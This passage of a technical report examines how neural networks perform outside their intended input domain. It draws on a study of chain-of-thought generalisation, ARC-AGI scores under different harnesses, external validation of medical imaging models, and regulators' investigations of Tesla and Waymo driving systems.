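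A company that builds a product on a general-purpose model can bound the inputs more easily. For example, it can restrict a chatbot to questions about insurance claims, in German, in conversations of up to 20 messages, and test it under those conditions.

### Small models with known training data

Researchers outside the large laboratories rarely know which texts a commercial model learned from, so they cannot tell whether a test question is new to it. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, avoided this problem by generating all the training data themselves. They studied chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. They hypothesized that these steps reproduce patterns from the training data, and that the method therefore stops working when the test data differ too much from those data.

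The data consist of strings of four letters, of which there are $26^4 = 456{,}976$. Operation F1 replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, starting again at A after Z. Operation F2 moves the first letter to the end. When asked to apply F1 and then F2 to APPL, the model should write NCCY as its intermediate step and CCYN as its answer. The main model was a very small four-layer transformer. It got every solution right on the combinations of operations in its training data.

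In the most informative test, the training data contained F1 followed by F2, F2 followed by F1, and F2 twice. These examples show what each operation does separately, so a learner could work out that applying F1 twice gives back the original string. When asked to apply F1 twice, the model gave a fully correct solution in at most 1% of cases. Its intermediate steps were correct, but its answers were wrong, apparently because it copied the pattern for F1 followed by F2. Given APPL, for example, it would correctly write NCCY as the intermediate step but then answer CCYN instead of APPL.

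Zhao and colleagues also found correct answers with wrong steps. F1 and F2 give the same result in either order, so a model that had learned only one order could copy its steps and still reach the right answer for the other. Grading only the answers would have missed this problem. To make the order affect the answer, they added an operation F3, which reverses the string. F2 followed by F3 turns APPL into ALPP, while F3 followed by F2 turns it into PPAL. Models trained on one order got 0% of the answers right on the other.

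String length mattered just as much. A model trained only on four-letter strings got none right with three or five letters, and it tended to add or drop letters to make four. Mixing lengths in the training text improved performance on new lengths, but padding every training input to one fixed length did not. In the standard's terms, string length is an attribute that any developer could have listed, and the fix was to make the training data cover more of its range.

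### Which of the zeros are informative

Some of the tests were impossible. In one, the training data contained only F2 twice and the test asked for F1 twice. F1 had never appeared in training, so it could have meant anything, as with the two worlds that agree on all the training data. No learner could have known the answer, so a score of 0% on this test doesn't distinguish a poor network from a perfect one.

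A similar doubt applies to the tests with altered formats, in which Zhao and colleagues inserted, deleted or replaced tokens at random. Replacing a letter of the string makes the answer for the original string impossible to recover, so part of the drop in performance may come from missing information.

Zhao and colleagues also offer a theorem, which limits the error on the test distribution to

$$R_{\text{test}} \le R_{\text{train}} + \Lambda\,\Delta + O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}}\right),$$

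where $\Delta$ measures how far the training and test distributions differ, $\Lambda$ is a constant that depends on the model and the task, $n$ is the number of training examples, and the bound holds with probability $1-\delta$. As with the bound of Ben-David and colleagues, a high value does not imply failure. According to a second theorem, the chance of a correct solution falls exponentially as a task becomes less familiar. But its proof assumes that each new letter, operation or combination multiplies that chance by a factor below one, which is close to assuming the conclusion. The case for the hypothesis rests on the experiments.

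The best-known objection concerns the model's size. In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, Goedecke puts it at about 600,000 parameters and doubts that the results carry over to models with billions. He also argues that the task is computation rather than reasoning, because it has a single fixed procedure, whereas reasoning models choose between approaches and change direction mid-solution. Finally, he objects that Zhao and colleagues do not compare the model with people, who also do badly outside their own fields.

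Zhao and colleagues partly addressed whether size matters by training models with between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters, and they found similar failures. They also fine-tuned two published models, which means they trained them further on their own data. These models gave random answers to the puzzles before fine-tuning and perfect ones afterwards, as long as the test matched the new training data.

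| Test after fine-tuning | LLaMA3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Same combinations of operations as in training | 100% | 100% |
| New combinations of familiar operations | 8.52% | 0.01% |
| One step, after training on two | 0% | 0% |
| Three steps, after training on two | 0% | 0.26% |
| 5% noise in the input | 32.30% | 9.96% |
| 10% noise in the input | 17.74% | 5.09% |

The numbers in the models' names are their parameter counts in billions. The larger model did worse on new combinations, so size alone does not solve the problem in this range. But the leading commercial models are probably much larger, and their users normally explain a task in words. These two models were given no explanation of F1 and could learn it only from examples that all had the same form. The result is therefore weaker evidence about general-purpose models without such fine-tuning than about narrowly fine-tuned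 ones, for which it is good evidence. An insurer that fine-tunes a model on two-page claims, for example, should test it on one-page and three-page claims before relying on it.

Goedecke's objection about language still holds, since the strings don't allow a change of approach. His comparison with people matters less here, because Clause 5.2 is about whether a network achieves its goal. A drop from 100% to 8.52% is a loss of performance even if a person's performance would drop as much.

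A little additional training on examples of the missing kind quickly raised accuracy, and larger models needed fewer examples. For strings with unfamiliar arrangements of letters, this worked only if the additional examples were very similar to the test strings. Zhao and colleagues take this to mean that the extra training extended the range of familiar inputs without teaching the model a general rule. Such training can still be enough if the developer knows which inputs are missing.

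### Reworded problems and other languages

With commercial models, testers can change a question without changing its answer. Zhao and colleagues describe 2024 work by Mirzadeh and colleagues, who found that adding an irrelevant clause to a mathematics problem sharply reduced the accuracy of some of the best models at the time. For example, a problem might ask how many apples Ana has left, and the tester might add that three of them are rather small. Any sensible specification for school arithmetic would include the altered problem, and the training data probably contain thousands like it. If a model failed on it, the cause would be an attribute that few developers would think to list, which is whether every sentence in the problem matters.

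Developers have replaced the models of 2024 several times since, so this result does not measure how well models of late 2026 perform. The design remains useful because it compares a model's answers on matched versions of the same problem, like the pairs of clear and foggy photographs. Testers can also change the numbers in a problem. A model that recalls a published solution may fail when 12 apples become 17, but a single failure could be an ordinary mistake, so testers would need many variants of many problems to find a pattern.

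Language is harder to vary in isolation, because a wrong answer to a translated problem may come from the model or from a poor translation. A fluent speaker therefore has to check the questions. Zhao and colleagues list transfer between languages among the shifts that their experiments do not cover. A model's score in Spanish is also poor evidence of its performance in Welsh, because the web contains far less Welsh. A company that serves Welsh speakers has to measure performance in Welsh, with the model it intends to use.

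### Scores on unfamiliar puzzles

The strongest evidence against a fixed limit comes from ARC-AGI, a series of benchmarks whose designers try to make every task new to the models. Each task in ARC-AGI-2 shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and apply it to another grid. At least two people without special expertise solved each task. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,455 teams entered a public competition on ARC-AGI-2 in 2025, and that the best entry scored 24% on hidden tasks.

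ARC Prize's *Results*, a table kept by the foundation behind the benchmark, lists scores of 92.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and 95.8% for GPT-6.2 in November. The competition's 24% is not strictly comparable, because the competition used its own hidden tasks and limited the hardware. Even so, a claim made in 2025 that these puzzles were a permanent limit of language models would have been wrong within about a year. Clause 5.2's restriction to *current* technology therefore matters in practice, since a domain specification written for one model may be too narrow for its successor.

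In March 2026, ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small games without instructions. The player has to discover by trial what the controls do and what counts as winning. People could solve all of them. As The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains, a model's score for a level depends on how many actions it needs:

$$\text{score} = \min\!\left(1,\ \left(\frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{model actions}}\right)^2\right).$$

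At launch, the human baseline came from the second-best of ten first-time players. A model that solved every level with four times as many actions as that baseline would score only 6.25%, so a low score can include levels that the model solved inefficiently. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

Every leading model scored below 1% at launch. By the autumn some were close to 100%, but others that did well on ARC-AGI-2 were not:

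| Model | Date in 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 September | 89.2% | 35.00% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28 September | 83.9% | 72.44% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | 17 October | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 5 November | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| GPT-6.2 | 17 November | 95.8% | 100.00% |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 did worse than Gemini 3.8 Flash on the grids but about twice as well in the games. Success with one kind of unfamiliar puzzle therefore may not predict success with another, although the test conditions may have differed between models.

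ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* covers two models from earlier in 2026, which scored 0.43% and 0.18% on the benchmark. One of their three common failures was to mistake a new game for one from their training data. The models also often worked out what a single action did without finding the general rule behind it, and sometimes won a level without learning how the game worked.

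The later gains may reflect better reasoning, training on similar games, or both. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, up from a previous record of 7.8%, and ARC Prize attributed the lead to better logical reasoning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed the model after the format of the games was public and could have trained it on similar ones, though there is no proof that it did. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before its first move, but scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

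This resembles the dispute over web-scale image data. On either explanation, the model came to perform well on a larger set of inputs. The difference matters to someone whose task is unlike any benchmark, because better reasoning would probably help with that task, while practice on puzzle games might not.

### The same model in two harnesses

A language model cannot play a game by itself. A program called a harness turns the state of the game into text, passes the model's chosen action back to the game, and decides how much of the past to include in the next input. It has the same place as the sensor between a camera's surroundings and an image network. If $g_1,\dots,g_t$ are the states of the game so far and $r_1,\dots,r_{t-1}$ are the model's earlier outputs, including its reasoning, then the input at step $t$ is

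$$x_t = h(g_1,\dots,g_t;\ r_1,\dots,r_{t-1}),$$

where $h$ is the harness. Two harnesses can give the same network different inputs in the same game.

OpenAI found a large effect of this kind in July 2026, after GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% on ARC Prize's semi-private games. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. The harness also deleted the oldest messages when the history exceeded 175,000 characters. In training and deployment, OpenAI instead keeps the reasoning in the conversation and summarizes older parts when the conversation gets too long, which it calls compaction. Turning on both features raised the score on the 25 public games from 13.3% to 38.3%,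 and the model produced about a sixth as many output tokens.

OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher figure. It describes retained reasoning as the first improvement and compaction as the next, but published a score only for the two together, so the size of each effect is unknown. The experiment still suggests that a firm whose chat software silently drops the oldest messages from long conversations may get much worse results than the same model gives elsewhere, even if every message is in a supported language and well under the length limit.

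ARC Prize then tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next flagship, using two of its own harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores on the semi-private games. Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
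| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The Standard harness is the same for every provider. It lets the model write notes and select which to carry forward, but it does not preserve the model's private reasoning. The Provider Adapter harness preserves that reasoning between requests, in a form that ARC Prize cannot read, and uses compaction for long conversations. ARC Prize's summary gives the best score with each harness, 62.7% and 99.9%, but these come from different effort settings. With the adapter, the effort setting hardly affects the score. The adapter runs cost about $17,000 to $23,000 each, compared with $26,000 to $50,000 for the Standard harness.

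Astra's 62.7% supports a claim about how it compares with other models that have the same simple interface. Testing this way fits ARC Prize's view that a future general intelligence should manage under these conditions. The 99.9% score supports a claim about how well Astra plays these games with the memory features that OpenAI designed for it. At the launch, OpenAI used the 99.9% as evidence that the model had reached the benchmark's ceiling. Many reports then compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects that comparison and admits that TNW's own launch coverage had made it too. On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large increase.

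Anyone who uses the programming interface can turn on the same features as the adapter, however, so the adapter is not a trick. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepts general settings that are open to all users but rejects harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark. He concedes that using different settings for different providers makes comparisons less even, but finds this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

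Scores from a harness built for particular games can be very misleading. In a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% in a known game with a hand-made harness and 0% in an unfamiliar one. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues report 95.35% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while OpenAI got 38.3% with the same model on the same public games. Their harness makes the model write the rules of each game as a program, check the program against what has happened so far and plan with it. ARC Prize has not verified the score, which is somewhat inflated because Zeng and colleagues took every game that scored below 80, reran it at a higher effort setting and kept the better result.

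Astra may have done worse under the Standard harness partly because the harness put it outside its training distribution, since OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning retained. But a player who forgets most of their thoughts after each move would also do worse, even at a familiar game. ARC Prize maintains that the harness supplies all the information needed to solve each game and leaves the model to decide what to write down. To separate the effect of unfamiliar conditions from the effect of forgetting, OpenAI would have to train a copy of the model under the Standard harness's conditions and test it there.

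Whichever cause is larger, a specification that listed only the games would not predict the score. It would also have to include what the software keeps from earlier steps, how it shortens a long history and which tools the model can use. A business whose software discards the model's reasoning between requests should not expect the performance that produced the 99.9% score. The Standard result comes from conditions closer to that business's, but only for games with fixed rules and definite goals, which ARC Prize considers much simpler than the real world.

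## Field studies in clinics and investigations of driving systems

Evidence about how networks perform on field inputs comes mainly from field studies and investigations. In a field study, researchers follow every case over some period and count the successes as well as the failures. In an investigation, officials try to explain reported failures. If a network was wrong for 50 of the 1,000 patients in a field study, its error rate was 5%. Officials investigating 50 crashes can't calculate a rate, because nobody counted the trips without crashes. But they can often reconstruct a failure second by second, including what the people involved were doing, which a count of errors leaves out.

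### Chest X-rays from three hospital systems

External validation means testing a model on data from a site or population that supplied none of its training data. Internal validation also uses new patients, but from the same source as the training data. An external test on stored images imitates what happens when a hospital buys a network trained elsewhere, but it isn't a field study, since no patient's treatment depends on it.

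Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, ran such tests with 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the network scores a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect network gives 1.

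| Training data | AUC on new patients from the same source | AUC elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | Mount Sinai 0.695, Indiana 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | NIH 0.717, Indiana 0.756 |
| NIH and Mount Sinai together | 0.931 | Indiana 0.815 |

All five external figures were lower than the internal ones, and three of the differences were statistically significant. The other two involved Indiana, where only 39 images showed pneumonia, so the test could easily have missed a real drop.

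The 0.931 is misleading, because the same network scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on the NIH patients alone. It did better on the mixture because pneumonia was far more common at Mount Sinai (34.2% of images) than at NIH (1.2%), so recognising the hospital helped it guess the diagnosis. The published accuracy figures imply that about 92% of the pneumonia cases in the joint test set came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the other images came from NIH. A rule that ignores the lungs and scores every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image has an AUC equal to the average of those two shares, or about 0.86. Zech and colleagues tried this rule and got 0.861.

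Zech and colleagues trained a network to recognise which hospital an image came from, and it correctly identified 99.95% of the NIH test images and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. Removing the token would have done little to hide the source, since on average 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify it with at least 95% certainty.

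Zech and colleagues tested separately whether the pneumonia networks used the hospital as a shortcut. Their training cohorts each had 20,000 patients, half from NIH and half from Mount Sinai, with pneumonia in 5% of the patients overall. Only the division of the cases between the hospitals varied. When both hospitals had a rate of 5%, the network scored 0.739 on new patients from the two hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When Mount Sinai had 9.9% and NIH 0.1%, it scored 0.899 on new patients from the two hospitals but 0.641 in Indiana. The score on patients from the two hospitals therefore rose because the training data contained a better shortcut. The decline in Indiana is less certain because the margins of error for the two scores overlap.

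If a hospital set the jointly trained network's threshold to catch at least 95% of pneumonia cases, the network would also flag 29% of the patients without pneumonia in the joint test set, but 77% of those in Indiana.

A developer might have specified the domain as frontal chest X-rays, which would have included all the Indiana images. This case has two of the three faults that can separate a specification from its use. The training data were unrepresentative, because they linked the hospital to the disease in a way that does not hold elsewhere. The specification would also have omitted an attribute that affected the output, the marks that each hospital leaves on its images. A network that serves a single hospital can learn the same kind of shortcut. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell with 100% accuracy whether a portable X-ray came from the wards or from the emergency department, where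 pneumonia was less common. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital stored the emergency images with inverted colours. Zech and colleagues discovered this only when they looked through the images by hand.

Some of the differences between hospitals may come from the patients and the labels rather than the network. The Mount Sinai patients were on average 16 years older than those at NIH, and the program that labelled their images counted pneumonia as present even if the radiologist had mentioned it only as a possibility. Zech and colleagues could not separate all these influences.

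### Other external tests

*External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) reviewed 83 studies covering 86 algorithms. According to AuntMinnie's *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?*, over 80% of the algorithms did worse on outside data, and 24% did substantially worse. A drop in performance is therefore normal, but usually not large. The review covered only algorithms with published outside tests, so these shares may not apply to the many never tested outside their original hospital.

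Performance can also rise on images from a new source. *Deep learning for classification of pediatric chest radiographs by WHO's standardized methodology* reports AUCs 5 to 11% higher on external images than on images from the study that supplied the training data. Human readers agreed on a larger share of the external images. The difference in performance came largely from how hard the images were to judge, as it did when Recht and colleagues repeated ImageNet. The result of an external test therefore depends on the difficulty of the cases and the quality of the labels as well as on the network, so a good result at one new hospital is weak evidence about the next.

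*Performance and Clinical Utility of Deep Learning*, a 2026 meta-analysis, combines studies of networks that detect age-related macular degeneration, a disease of the retina, in photographs of the eye. The networks did slightly better in the nine studies with external validation, where they identified 91% of patients with the disease and correctly classified 94% of those without it, than in the five studies without external validation, where the figures were 90% and 91%. But the two groups contain different networks, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when one network moves to a new place. Developers may also be more willing to submit good networks for external testing than poor ones.

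The networks caught 88% of cases in primary care and 94% in specialist hospitals, a difference that could be due to chance. Only two studies used smartphone cameras. The confidence interval for the share of healthy patients correctly cleared ran from 49% to 97%, so a clinic that wants to use phones has very little evidence to rely on.

The relevant comparison for clause 5.2 is between internal and external results for the same network, and it can be rare. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, another review from 2026, covers 13 studies of networks that look for breast cancer in three-dimensional X-ray images. Eight studies had external patients and six had internal ones, but only one had both. Twelve of the 13 were retrospective, meaning the researchers analysed past cases. In *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*,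 Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025) restricted their review to studies that report both internal and external validation. They describe concern about unfamiliar hospitals, scanners and patients as a major barrier to clinical use.

### Eye photographs that a system refuses

Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness, but doctors can find the damage early in a photograph of the back of the eye. Google developed a network to detect this damage and tested it on images from Thailand's national screening programme. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) reports the results for 25,326 gradable images. Because the test covered only photographs that were good enough to judge, its results apply only to patients whose photographs meet that standard.

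Google then studied the system in eleven ordinary clinics in Thailand, where Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*. Normally, a nurse looked at the photographs and then sent them to an ophthalmologist. The new system assessed the photographs itself, but it rejected any below its minimum image quality.

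This is how a system should treat inputs outside its domain, and the network probably made fewer mistakes because of it. But a patient whose photograph is refused gets no result. The clinic has to take another photograph or send the patient to a specialist, and the system was supposed to save some of that work. If the system refuses a share $r$ of the patients and is right about a share $a$ of the rest, the share of all patients who get a correct result is

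$$(1-r)\,a.$$

Suppose $a$, the accuracy that the developer reports, is 95%. If the system refuses no patients, 95% of them get a correct result, but if it refuses 20%, only 76% do. A stricter quality limit might raise $a$ to 98% while increasing refusals to 30%, and the share of patients with a correct result would then fall to 69%.

Refusals are also unlikely to be spread evenly. A clinic that can't darken its examination room may get dim photographs of nearly everyone, and a cataract can blur the picture in any room. The people who get no result may therefore be concentrated in the clinics with the worst facilities or among patients with another eye disease. These photographs lie outside the network's domain. Retraining the network is one possible remedy, but better cameras or darker rooms would also bring more of the inputs inside the domain.

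*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* describes a later prospective trial in Thailand, in which the researchers enrolled patients first and recorded the results as they came in. Between December 2018 and March 2020 they screened 7,940 people for inclusion and analysed 7,651. The clinics referred 2,412 patients, or 31.5%, because of eye disease, poor eyesight or ungradable images. Patients with unusable photographs therefore got an appointment, but this gave specialists more work. The network was 94.7% accurate at detecting sight-threatening disease. Retina specialists also checked every image as a precaution, so the trial is better evidence for the network's accuracy than for its safety without such checks.

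### Tesla Autopilot and limits that the driver enforces

Rejecting an input is harder on the road because the car is already moving. Either the driver or the software has to keep the system within its operational design domain, the conditions under which it is designed to work. With a driver-enforced limit, the manufacturer states the conditions and the driver has to respect them. The software applies a system-enforced limit itself and does not start, warns the driver or stops the car when the conditions aren't met.

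Tesla's Autopilot combines cruise control that keeps a distance from the car ahead with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. It is a Level 2 system, so a human driver must supervise it at all times. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) states that the company designed Autosteer for controlled-access highways, which have no crossings, and that drivers must keep their hands on the wheel and pay attention. The software would not start under certain conditions, and it might warn the driver or reduce speed when its abilities were limited. The remedy in the same report includes extra checks for drivers who use Autosteer outside such highways, which shows that Tesla had left the choice of road largely to the driver and continued to do so after the recall.

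The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation in August 2021 after several Teslas on Autopilot had hit emergency vehicles stopped on or beside the road. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) describes a review of 191 crashes of all kinds. The investigators excluded 85 because of other causes or insufficient information. In about a quarter of the remaining 106, the main factor appeared to be that the driver was using the system in conditions where the owner's manual warned of limitations, such as on certain types of road or in rain, snow or ice.

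It is tempting to conclude that Autopilot is more dangerous outside its intended conditions. That may well be true, but the figure can't show it without a denominator. If a share $q$ of the crashes and a share $m$ of the miles fall outside the intended conditions, then the risk per mile outside, divided by the risk per mile inside, is

$$\frac{q/(1-q)}{m/(1-m)}.$$

Suppose $q$ is 25%. If drivers covered 5% of their Autopilot miles outside the intended conditions, the risk there was 6.3 times as high as within them. If they covered 25% of their miles there, the risk was the same, and if they covered 40%, it was half as high.

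NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) explains why even an overall crash rate could not be calculated. Tesla mostly receives crash data from its cars when an airbag or a similar device deploys, and airbags deploy in only 18% of police-reported crashes. Data may also fail to reach Tesla because the car has no mobile signal or the crash breaks its antenna. NHTSA found crashes on Autopilot that Tesla had not learned about from its own data.

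Crashes with emergency vehicles started the investigation. NHTSA examined sixteen crashes with emergency or road maintenance vehicles, and all of them happened on controlled-access highways, the type of road Autopilot was intended for. Where there was video, the driver could have seen the scene for an average of eight seconds. Autopilot gave up control, on average, less than one second before impact. The specification may have left out stationary vehicles in the lane, or the training data may have contained too few examples of them. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right because NHTSA did not publish the training data or separate tests of the network.

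NHTSA had reviewed 956 crashes by August 2023. According to its *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), 467 of them were relevant and fell into three groups.

- In 145 crashes, the car left a slippery road. NHTSA describes use in such conditions as outside Tesla's recommendations, so these are the clearest cases of operation outside the domain. But the network may have seen the lane perfectly well while the tyres lost their grip.
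- In 111 crashes, the driver had turned the wheel enough to switch off Autosteer, apparently without noticing, while the cruise control kept going. No error by the network is needed to explain these.
- In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. Thirteen of these were fatal, and 14 people died.

In frontal crashes, usually both the system and the driver failed to react in time. In 59 of the 109 frontal crashes for which NHTSA had enough data, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard for at least five seconds. In one fatal crash, in Virginia in July 2023, a Model Y drove at highway speed into a lorry that was turning across its path. Tesla had not designed Autosteer for roads with cross traffic, such as that one. NHTSA described the system's failures only in general terms, giving "obstacle detection and/or forward path planning" as examples of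 what could be at fault. A detection fault would be a failure to recognise the obstacle, while a planning fault would be a bad decision about a scene that the network had recognised correctly.

Autopilot's check on driver attention was weak. Among eleven of the earlier crashes with emergency or maintenance vehicles, nine cars gave no warning about inattention until the last minute before the crash, and all the drivers had their hands on the wheel. NHTSA concluded that such weak controls did not suit a system that operated so permissively.

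Tesla recalled all 2,031,220 affected cars in December 2023 but said it did not agree with NHTSA's analysis. It described the defect as controls that might not be enough to prevent driver misuse. The remedy was a software update with more prominent warnings, additional checks and a suspension for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Tesla gave no cause for the defect in its report and did not claim that the update made the network better at recognising obstacles.

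In April 2024, NHTSA opened a second inquiry into whether the remedy worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes after the update and notes that one part of the remedy required the owner to opt in and that a driver could easily reverse it. According to Tesla's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2025), 98.6% of the cars had the update by July 2025, but this figure doesn't show how many drivers now keep to the intended roads.

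### Full Self-Driving in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) also steers on city streets, and the version sold as "Supervised" still needs an attentive driver. It detects the road and other vehicles with cameras alone. When Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, it added a runtime monitor that is supposed to detect when visibility is too poor for the cameras and warn the driver. The system therefore partly enforces the limit on visibility, but the driver has to take over after the warning.

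That limit remains unclear. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) collects public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk. Tesla wrote that FSD "isn't limited to select highways or specific conditions" and that it can drive in a whiteout. Musk wrote that it "can operate in all conditions". NHTSA has asked Tesla whether these statements are accurate. Tesla does state in a footnote on its website that FSD requires active supervision, but this requirement applies to the driver and doesn't restrict the weather in which FSD can be used.

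NHTSA began this investigation in October 2024 with four crashes and upgraded it to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026. The agency must take this step before it can seek a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal, with six more under review. In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, the monitor failed to detect common conditions such as glare, or warned the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

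Tesla began developing an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. Tesla's own analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had already been installed. Tesla has also publicly claimed that a new way of processing the camera signal, which it calls direct photon counting, eliminates the problem with glare. When NHTSA closed the first stage of the investigation, it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. Tesla also told the agency that limits in its data and labels had kept it from identifying crashes consistently, so NHTSA suspects there were more.

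Which fault occurred depends on the specification. If Tesla's public statements count as the specification, a foggy road is inside the domain, and poor performance there would suggest that the training data were unrepresentative or that the developers had neglected an attribute such as fog density. If Tesla intended FSD only for clear views, the images lay outside the domain, and the monitor should have detected this earlier. Perhaps no network could have done better with those images. Strong glare can hide the car ahead, and the missing information would then have to come from another sensor. NHTSA has asked about an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers particularly relevant to the limits of a camera-only system.

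In July 2026, while the investigation was still at the engineering analysis stage, NHTSA sent Tesla a letter with 24 groups of questions, some of which could help to distinguish between these explanations. NHTSA asked how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust were in the training, validation and test data for two versions of the monitor, and how often each version was right or wrong. It also asked why a 2024 update had changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its sound. If drivers missed the silent yellow alert, the fault would be in the warning, even where the monitor had detected the fog correctly.

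The agency also requested the miles driven each month in each mode. With those figures and a complete count of the crashes, it could calculate crashes per mile on FSD. It still could not calculate the rate that matters most here, crashes per mile in poor visibility, because it didn't ask Tesla to break down those miles by visibility. Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to reply.

Another question concerns Tesla's changes to reduce false alarms about visibility, which can make a car brake for no reason. A monitor with a lower threshold would detect more fog but interrupt more harmless trips. These interruptions are the same kind of problem as the refused photographs in Thailand, except that a driver who takes over at speed may have only seconds to do so.

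### Waymo and limits that the system enforces

Waymo runs taxis without a driver, so passengers cannot be expected to keep them within their operating conditions. The company sets limits on where and when the taxis may drive, which it calls the approved scope of operation, and enforces these limits through its software, maps and weather controls.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an event on 20 April 2026, when an empty taxi came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road. The car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. The Miami Herald's *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* reports that this happened in San Antonio during severe weather. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because they might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a higher-speed road.

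In this case the system had detected the hazard, so a simple failure to recognise an unfamiliar input can't explain the event. The error came later, when the system chose how to respond. In its report, Waymo left the cause field blank and did not say whether a neural network or a fixed rule made that choice. Until that day, the approved scope had included the road in that weather. The closest of the three faults is therefore an incomplete specification, because the scope allowed a condition that the system couldn't handle safely.

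Waymo narrowed the domain the same day by changing its maps and weather controls to keep the cars away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. It was still working on a permanent remedy when it filed the report in May. The interim measure can prevent such an event without improving the network, but people in those places can't get a Waymo taxi in bad weather. The measure also depends on predicting where the water will be.

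A second recall shows how little a manufacturer's report may reveal about the network. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 vehicles that could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. On six occasions in April, cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo attributes the defect to giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". If the cars failed to recognise the zones, the training data may have lacked similar cones and signs, but more pictures of cones might not have helped if the cars recognised the zones and gave priority to something else. Waymo's software update addressed both possibilities, so its success would not show which one was responsible.

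Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on the problem and began to resume it on 25 June. It could do this because it owns every car and controls where each one goes. Tesla, whose customers choose their own roads, responded to the Autopilot investigation by giving two million drivers stronger warnings. But Waymo added restrictions for flooded roads and closed ramps only after its cars had driven into them, so its control over the cars did not prevent the first incidents.

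## Engineering trials of detecting inputs outside the domain

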